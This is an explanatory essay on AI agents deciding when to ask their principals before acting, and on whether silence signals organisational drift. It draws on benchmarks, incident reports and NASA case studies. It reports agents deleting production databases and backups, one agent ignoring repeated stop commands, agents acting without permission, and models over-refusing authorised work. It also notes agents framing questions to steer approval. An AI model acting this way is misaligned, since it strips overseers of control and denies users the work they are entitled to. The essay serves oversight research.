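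These results don't show that firms should make their agents ask more, because the agents chose when to ask, and whatever led them to ask may also have kept them within bounds. For example, an agent may ask about a payment because its instructions make it fairly obvious that payments are sensitive, and for the same reason it would not have made the payment even if it hadn't asked. Adjusting for subject area doesn't remove this problem, because the boundary can be much more obvious in one finance task than in another.

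The timing of the questions is another problem with the comparison. Among the runs in which the agent contacted the user at any point, 313 included an overstep. In 214 of those, every question came after the first overstep, so no question could have prevented it. The comparison therefore mixes agents that sought permission with agents that reported back after overstepping. This doesn't explain why agents that asked overstepped less, since these 214 runs raise their rate.

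The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It was scripted to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed, however the agent justified it. Real people are less attentive, like the testers who approved dangerous commands while coding. Even if asking restrained the agents in the simulation, it might restrain them much less when a tired manager answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking first can help an agent stay within its authority, but they want studies with real principals before anyone treats the association as causal. A more direct test would randomly require some agents to ask before certain actions and let others decide for themselves whether to ask. Until someone runs that test, the figures are a reason for a firm to try requiring questions, but they can't be used to estimate how much it would gain.

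### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined what bothers people who use agents every day, which simulations can't show. It searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for complaints about how an agent had handled a task. A language model sorted the complaints into 23 categories and found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts.

Mittal and colleagues define under-escalation as taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking the user's permission. It made up 4.2% of the failures (276 reports). Over-escalation, asking when the agent should have gone ahead, made up 1.2% (81 reports). Another 7.5% were cases where agents did work outside the task, which a user might also describe as a failure to ask. The two largest categories were agents that kept running without making progress, at 15.4%, and agents that broke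 an explicit instruction, at 13.0%.

The percentages are shares of complaints, so 4.2% is not the share of actions in which agents fail to ask. Nobody knows how many actions the agents took, or how often they asked when they should have. The ratio of 276 to 81 also doesn't show that asking too little is more common than asking too much, because people post about a deleted database, but few would bother to post about an unnecessary question. And users can't complain that an agent settled something without asking if they never notice it.

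A follow-up study by Mittal and colleagues suggests that both effects are real. They showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, and 14 to 17 of them rated each category. The users rated over-escalation among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered under-escalation serious but hard to notice. How often users had experienced each failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit, with a correlation of 0.03. Most of the Reddit posts also came from communities interested in programming or in running models at home, so they provide little evidence about agents that sell fruit or handle returns.

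### Agents that hold back too much

Other tests show agents stopping when they should have gone ahead. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), Serdar and Mertayak had models judge proposed workplace actions. According to Pochampally, the models held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. Pochampally also cites *AgentBoundary* (2026), in which Yang and colleagues found that models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky.

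This seems to conflict with DelegationBench, where most models acted too readily by the students' standard. One likely reason is that the studies count different things as errors. An unsafe action usually looks dangerous, and developers have trained models for years to avoid danger. An action can also be harmless but unauthorised, like moving a meeting when the user asked only for a report on the calendar. A model that relies on how risky an action looks would stop too often when actions look dangerous and too rarely when they are harmless but unauthorised. This is only a partial explanation, because the models in DelegationBench responded strongly to whether the user had requested the action.

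*SteerBench-Work* also tested only judgments. Models may hold back less when they do the work themselves, as they did in DelegationBench. A firm could therefore see too many refusals in its tests and loosen its instructions, even though its agents already ask too little in practice.

Even in DelegationBench, every model held back in at least 19% of the scenarios where the students would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of acting too readily and the highest rate of holding back. Only telling a model to be more careful might likewise reduce the first error but increase the second, and each needless question leaves people less attention for important ones. A better instruction would specify which kinds of action require asking first and which don't.

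### Two deletions

In each of two well-known incidents from 2026, an agent deleted something its user wanted to keep, but the incidents raise different questions about asking before acting.

In April, a coding agent working in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, together with its backups. The deletion took roughly nine seconds, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which classified 695 reported incidents with AI systems. The paper lists the case as a failure that people could see but had no meaningful opportunity to stop.

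If the agent's instructions did not cover the deletion, the legal considerations clearly favour asking first. The loss was large, and deleting the backups removed the obvious way to undo it. It is also hard to think of an emergency in which a company would do better to lose its database than to wait an hour for an answer. A deletion can finish in nine seconds, so having someone watch the screen is no substitute for asking beforehand. The agent's own judgment is a weak safeguard, because the models in DelegationBench varied in how they responded to whether an action could be undone. The database could instead be set to block any deletion until a named person confirms it through a channel the agent cannot use.

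If the instructions forbade the deletion, the agent disobeyed them. An agent made by Replit, another coding company, did this in July 2025 when it deleted a company founder's production database after the founder had ordered a freeze on all changes. The instructions already covered the situation, so the agent had no gap to fill.

In the second incident, in February 2026, an AI agent used by Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher, began deleting large numbers of messages from her Gmail inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues record that it continued despite repeated commands to stop.

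Even if Yue had never mentioned deletion before, her first command to stop was an explicit instruction, and the agent breached it with every message it deleted after receiving it. The command made clear what she wanted, so the agent had nothing to ask her.

Better judgment about when to ask could have saved the messages deleted before that command, but not those deleted afterward. To save those, Yue needed a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as cutting off its access to the mailbox.

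## Whether failing to ask shows that an organisation has drifted

Yue's agent clearly departed from her direction, because she told it to stop and it carried on. It is harder to tell whether agents have departed from direction when they received no order because they never asked for one. Suppose that in June the mail-order firm's agents stop delivering to a group of islands because parcels sent there lose money. The owner is at her desk all week, but nobody mentions it to her. When she finds out in September, she may suspect that the firm has drifted, meaning that its conduct has lastingly departed from what she directs or would direct.

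### The argument from silence

Her suspicion rests on five premises:

1. The gap was important.
2. The firm noticed it.
3. The firm could have asked a human in time.
4. No standing instruction covered it.
5. Nobody asked.

She concludes that the firm has drifted. Any of the premises may be false, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if they are all true.

The importance of a gap depends on what the agents could know when they decided. The islands bring in forty orders a month, so dropping them looks minor. It may matter a great deal to the owner if she grew up on one of them, but the agents had no way to know that.

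A firm can also have all the relevant facts without noticing that it faces a decision. One agent may have recorded the losses, another raised the delivery charge until orders stopped, and a third answered the complaints. Each did a routine task, and none considered whether the firm should serve the islands.

Whether a human could have answered in time depends partly on how busy people were. If people spent the day answering more valuable questions, the agents were right not to ask this one, but that excuse becomes weaker over three months.

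The premise about standing instructions does not cover inferred wishes, which can also give an agent authority. If the owner had dropped every other loss-making destination within a week of hearing about the losses, the agents had good evidence of what she would say. So the argument needs the stronger premise that the agents had neither an instruction nor good evidence of her wishes.

Someone may also have asked in a way that the agents' records don't show, such as by a phone call from the warehouse. An answer from a manager agent would not count unless it was based on something said by a person with the authority to decide.

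If every premise is true, it follows only that the agents failed to ask once. Drift is a lasting condition, and a single omission may be an ordinary mistake. The owner might also have dropped the islands herself. To infer drift from the silence, she needs to add either that not asking is itself a departure from her direction, or that firms rarely stay silent about important gaps unless they have departed from human direction in some other way.

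### Silence as a departure in itself

An agent acts subject to the principal's control, and a principal can't control decisions she never hears about. Suppose a firm's agents go a year without asking the owner anything important, yet decide every matter as she would have. They still know only what she wanted when she last told them. If she changed her mind, they would carry on as before until she happened to notice. On this view, the firm is no longer under her direction, even though she would have made the same decisions.

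The weakness of this view is that an owner also directs who decides. If agents change where the firm delivers without asking, they depart from her directions if she reserved that choice for herself, but not if she told them to settle such things themselves. Most gaps in instructions fall between these cases, so the agents have to infer whether she would want to be asked.

She may also keep her chance to decide if the agents send her a daily list of changes and she can reverse any of them. She can then overrule the decision about the islands the next morning. The list doesn't help if nobody can reverse the decision, or if the list is too long for her to read.

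Failing to ask amounts to drift in itself only when it persists on matters the principal would want to decide. A single failure to ask about such a matter breaches the agent's duty.

### Silence as a sign of something else

The owner may care less about who decides than about whether the firm still serves her aims. Its agents' failure to ask her could be a sign that it doesn't. Agents that have come to pursue low delivery costs for their own sake gain nothing by asking her about the islands, since she might say no. Agents with an outdated picture of her wishes don't ask because they have no doubt about what she wants. Either kind of drift would make the firm ask less than a sound one.

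If she reviews fifty decisions that the agents made without asking her and finds that she would have made the same ones, she has good evidence against this suspicion and can see that the firm still seems to serve her aims. She can still complain that the agents took away her chance to decide, because she may have wanted to make those decisions herself.

Failing to ask is weaker evidence of drift if organisations that have not drifted also often fail to ask. They may well do so, since no model in DelegationBench asked in more than a fifth of the scenarios when it had to act.

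### What one silence is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of firms have drifted, and that drifted firms stay silent on 60% of important gaps and sound firms on 30%. Out of 1,000 firms, 50 have drifted and 950 are sound. If each meets one important gap, 30 drifted firms and 285 sound ones stay silent. A silent firm therefore has a 30 in 315 chance of having drifted, or about 10%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of drift start at 1 to 19. Each silence is twice as likely in a drifted firm, so it doubles the odds. Five independent silences multiply the odds by 32, giving 32 to 19, or a probability of about 63%.

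| What the owner observes | Chance that the firm has drifted |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One silence | 10% |
| Five independent silences | 63% |
| Five silences and five questions | 9% |
| Five silences with a single cause | 10% |

Questions are also evidence, and they count against drift. A drifted firm asks in roughly 40% of important gaps and a sound one in roughly 70%, so each question multiplies the odds of drift by 4/7. If a firm stays silent in five of ten important gaps and asks in the other five, the probability of drift is therefore about 9%, barely above where it started. An owner who searches the records only for silences will find them in any firm, since even a sound one with 100 important gaps stays silent in about 30.

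The 63% figure is also right only if the silences are independent, and silences from copies of one model are not. Suppose that 30% of sound firms run a model that never asks about important gaps, and the other 70% run one that always asks. Among drifted firms, 60% run the silent model. The average rates are the same as before, but the first silence now shows which model a firm runs, so the next four add no information. The chance of drift is still about 10% after five silences, and it would be the same after 2,000 silences about opened goods.

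Real agents probably fall between these extremes, since a model may ask about refunds but not about deliveries. Failures to ask give more independent evidence when they come from different models, or from both people and software.

Failing to ask is also weaker evidence of drift if the model rarely asks anyone anything. If sound firms fail to ask about important gaps 90% of the time and drifted firms 95% of the time, five independent failures to ask raise the probability of drift only from 5% to about 6%.

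### Innocent reasons for asking less

A fall in the number of questions looks more suspicious than a consistently low number, because something must have changed. But the fall could have several causes other than drift, and the owner can check for each.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would point to drift |
|---|---|---|
| The agents predict her better | Her own answers, given without seeing theirs, match their decisions more often | Matches become rarer as questions fall |
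| Fewer new situations arise | Sales and complaint records show fewer unfamiliar cases | New kinds of case keep arriving and nobody asks about them |
| She has delegated more | A dated instruction from her covers the decisions | The agents rely on a power that nobody can trace to a person |
| She discourages questions | Questions return when she invites them | Questions stay rare after she invites them |
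| The model rarely asks anyway | The same model is just as silent in a test outside the firm | The firm's agents ask less than the same model does elsewhere |

None of these observations is conclusive. For example, questions may stay rare after an invitation because the invitation never reached the agents' instructions.

Some of these explanations do not involve drift at first but can lead to it. An owner who snaps at every question may end up with agents whose understanding of what she wants is two years out of date, and the firm may then drift. A firm whose agents have never asked questions has not changed, but it may still act differently from how its owner would direct.

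### How asking changes in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on how often agents in everyday use stop to ask. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 to early 2026, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

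Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. The data don't show how many moments called for a question, so they can't show how often the agent failed to ask. Most of its pauses were for reasons other than getting permission. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them, asked for test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, asked for clarification of a vague request in 13%, and sought approval before acting in 11%.

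Users' oversight changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so somebody who counted only approvals might wrongly conclude that they had lost control of their agents. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They may also have interrupted more because they had harder tasks, which need more correction.

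Two other figures fit the innocent explanations. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, found that one prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. This difference is consistent with experts delegating more widely or more clearly.

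The same analysis suggests that it is better to watch which decisions agents make than how many questions they ask. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80% of those on how to do it. The mail-order firm's owner would have little to worry about if the agents chose all the couriers and box sizes, but it would deserve a closer look if they also gradually took over deciding what the firm sells and where, even if the number of questions stayed the same.

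Agents sometimes ask for approval less often because a supplier has changed a setting. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic began making its automated check the default in Claude Code. A firm using Claude Code might have seen approval requests almost disappear within a week, even though its owner and aims had not changed.

In Anthropic's data, less asking was not associated with more harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weak evidence about cause, because users chose their own settings, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. Still, if not asking were a reliable sign of departure from what users want, the sessions with the automated check would probably have had the higher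 rate.

All these figures come from one company's products and mostly concern software, where people can run the code to see whether it works. The owner of a mail-order firm may take much longer to discover that an agent has made a bad decision about customers. In their study of AI incidents, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up. So two firms' agents may ask, and cause harm, at very different rates even if they run the same model.

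### Hospital units that reported more errors

Research on human organisations gives another reason to be cautious about counts. Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors, but she found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74.

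Edmondson's explanation was that people in well-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking largely matched the rates. Coaching also correlated more strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than with errors that also appeared in the charts (0.31, not statistically significant). If the well-led units had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown the pattern more clearly.

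Edmondson studied only eight units, and she acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were discovered. Later findings are mixed. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* reviews six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. But three of those four relied on what nurses themselves reported or recorded. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of cancer radiotherapy in which staff who felt less safe speaking up were more likely than physicians to use the reporting system.

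A count of questions is ambiguous in the same way as a count of reported errors. If the owner gets forty questions a month from one warehouse and two from another, the first may have more problems or may only be more open about them. The comparison is imperfect because nurses may keep quiet for fear of blame, while an AI agent's readiness to ask depends on its training and instructions. But an impatient owner might change those instructions, for example by adding "don't bother me with returns" after a bad week.

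### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The decision to launch comes close to meeting every premise of the argument from silence.

On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals might not work in the cold forecast for the morning. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard that Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall centre, wanted to alert the shuttle programme's manager, one level up. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to escalate the warning, although there was time to do so before the launch at 11:38 the next morning. The commission found that the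 people who approved the launch did not know of the engineers' objections and would very probably have decided against it if they had known all the facts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case as an example of an organisation that breaks its own rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that in the thirteenth month of her research she examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". She concluded that the accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct.

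Vaughan did find that NASA's standards had moved. When shuttles came back with damaged seals, engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made the next case seem more normal. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), she calls this the normalization of deviance. Her 1996 book on the launch also describes "structural secrecy". Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains this as the way divided work and layers of hierarchy prevented anyone from putting all the information together.

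Vaughan's account creates a problem for the argument from silence. If NASA's managers followed the rules on what to report, a check for breaches of those rules would have found nothing wrong. Their judgement of what was worth reporting had drifted. An organisation that decides for itself which gaps are important can therefore drift without seeming to break its duty to ask. For example, the mail-order firm's agents might escalate every complaint they consider serious, yet consider more and more complaints minor.

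The case also shows why repeated failures to ask may be only slightly stronger evidence of drift than a single failure. After a seal failed in 1985, the manager of the booster project put a constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The commission found that his superiors knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. All six waivers came from one manager who thought there was ample margin for safety, so they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

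Asking does not prove that an organisation is sound, either. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return after foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for satellite pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers refused. Vaughan again found gradual acceptance, this time of foam strikes. Yet investigators also found that NASA had halted launches in the same period to fix other technical problems. An organisation may therefore drift on one kind of decision and remain careful about others, so the owner of the mail-order firm would do better to ask which of the firm's decisions have drifted.

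### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. Twenty-six people died, according to the US General Accounting Office's review *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). Scott Snook, who studied the accident, coined the term "practical drift" for what he found. He defined it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures", as quoted in the safety magazine ISHN.

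Gradual drift is hard to detect by looking for questions that agents failed to ask, because it can consist of many small adjustments that don't seem to require asking. If the mail-order firm's agents shorten the return period for one product by a day each month, they may never encounter a gap in their instructions that seems important enough to ask about.

Snook's definition suggests comparing what the agents do with the written procedures, without counting questions. This comparison would catch the shorter return periods, but it would have missed much of what Vaughan describes, because NASA's managers were following their procedures. It can also raise false alarms when the owner has approved a local practice that departs from an outdated rule. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, study the same accident as a lack of adequate control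 over safety at each level of the organisation. Under their approach, the owner would check whether somebody at each level could still notice and correct a departure.

### Why counting questions misleads

The owner can count the questions she received, but not the ones that the agents could have sent, because an unasked question leaves no record. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had a similar difficulty noticing who was missing. It heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. It also recorded that nobody had thought to invite them to the discussion on the eve of the launch.

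The owner also cannot rely on the agents' own view of whether they should have asked. Reinartz told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he still considered the discussion thorough and professional. An agent that thought a question unnecessary will probably still think so months later, especially if the same model reviews the decision.

If she instead set a target, such as fifty questions a week, the agents could meet it most easily by asking about minor matters like packing tape. She would then learn nothing new about important decisions.

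The agents can also frame a question to get the answer they want. Suppose the cold store's agents ask the grower, "May we accept £60,000 to avoid losing all your fruit?" She will probably say yes. She might say no if they added that a repair firm was coming at two and that her insurance would pay £80,000. If she says yes without knowing this, the records will still show that the agents consulted a human and that she approved.

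People can frame a question in a particular way without meaning to. Sheila Widnall, who helped to investigate the loss of Columbia, suggested that NASA had moved from requiring proof that a flight was safe to requiring proof that it was unsafe. Managers who ask "Can you show that this is dangerous?" will get a different answer from those who ask "Can you show that this is safe?", even if the engineers and the data are the same.

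### Rates by importance

A better measure is the share of important gaps that the agents ask about. The next table shows how this share can differ from the total. The mail-order firm has 100 important gaps and 1,900 minor ones on each of two days.

| | Day in January | Day in June |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about important gaps | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Questions about minor gaps | 30 of 1,900 | 160 of 1,900 |
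| All questions | 100 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 |

The agents now fail to ask about 60% of important gaps, up from 30%. In the earlier example, the sound firm's rate was 30% and the drifted firm's was 60%. The agents still seem to consult people more, because the total number of questions has doubled.

The owner should define importance herself, using features that anyone can check, such as the sum involved, whether the decision can be undone, and how many customers it affects. If the agents decide which gaps are important, their standards may slide as NASA's did. She also needs to estimate how many important gaps there were, including those that no agent asked about. She can do this from records that exist whether or not an agent asks, such as payments, deletions and price changes.

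It would also help if agents recorded each decision not to ask, with the reason. The protocol by Shahid and colleagues keeps records in a log that participants can add to but can't remove anything from. A log like this would let the owner check later whether "standing instruction from March" was a true reason, but it would not include gaps the agents never noticed.

### Planted test cases

To find those, the owner can create gaps herself. She might place a fake order for an unusual product, or have a colleague pose as a customer with a request that no instruction covers. She then knows how many gaps there were, and she can decide in advance whether the agents should ask about each one.

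The test cases should come in pairs, like those in DelegationBench. In one version, a customer asks the firm to archive an old account, and in the other, the customer asks it to erase the account permanently. Agents that ask only about the erasure are responding to whether the action can be undone. If they ask about both, they are probably over-escalating, and if they ask about neither, they are failing to ask when they should. The owner should run the tests in the agents' ordinary work rather than ask them what they would do, since Pochampally found that models ask less when they act. To prevent real harm, she could use the protocol's "shadow" mode, which lets a firm evaluate new agents before their output affects anyone.

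Suppose she plants 20 cases in which the agents should ask, and flags a firm if its agents fail to ask in ten or more. With the earlier failure rates of 30% for sound firms and 60% for drifted ones, and if the cases are independent, the test would flag about 87% of drifted firms and about 5% of sound ones. But only one firm in twenty has drifted, so about half of the flagged firms would still be sound. If one model handles every case, the failures may also reflect only how that model usually behaves. Running the same cases on that model outside the firm would help her tell whether they do.

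### Audits of decisions made without asking

Planted cases show whether the agents ask, but not whether their decisions suit the owner. To find that out, somebody has to look at real decisions that the agents made without consulting anyone.

If the firm reviews a random 20 of its 2,000 gaps a day, on average only one will be important. It should review more of the important ones, say ten important and ten minor. It should still include minor ones, because some important decisions may have been wrongly classified as minor.

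For each decision, the owner should see the facts the agents had at the time, but not what they chose or how it turned out. She then says what she would have decided and whether she would have wanted the agents to ask. If she knew the outcome, she would tend to approve of lucky guesses, just as the grower would approve a sale after seeing the rest of the fruit rot.

Suppose she reviews 100 important decisions this way. In 80 she would have decided the same and did not need to hear about it. In 12 she would have decided the same but wanted to be asked, so the agents took away her chance to decide but did not harm her other aims. In the other 8 she would have chosen differently.

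With eight disagreements in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so 11 disagreements in the next quarter's audit would give her little evidence of drift. If there were 25, and most concerned deliveries, she would have good evidence that the firm had drifted in how it treats distant customers, however many questions its agents had asked her.
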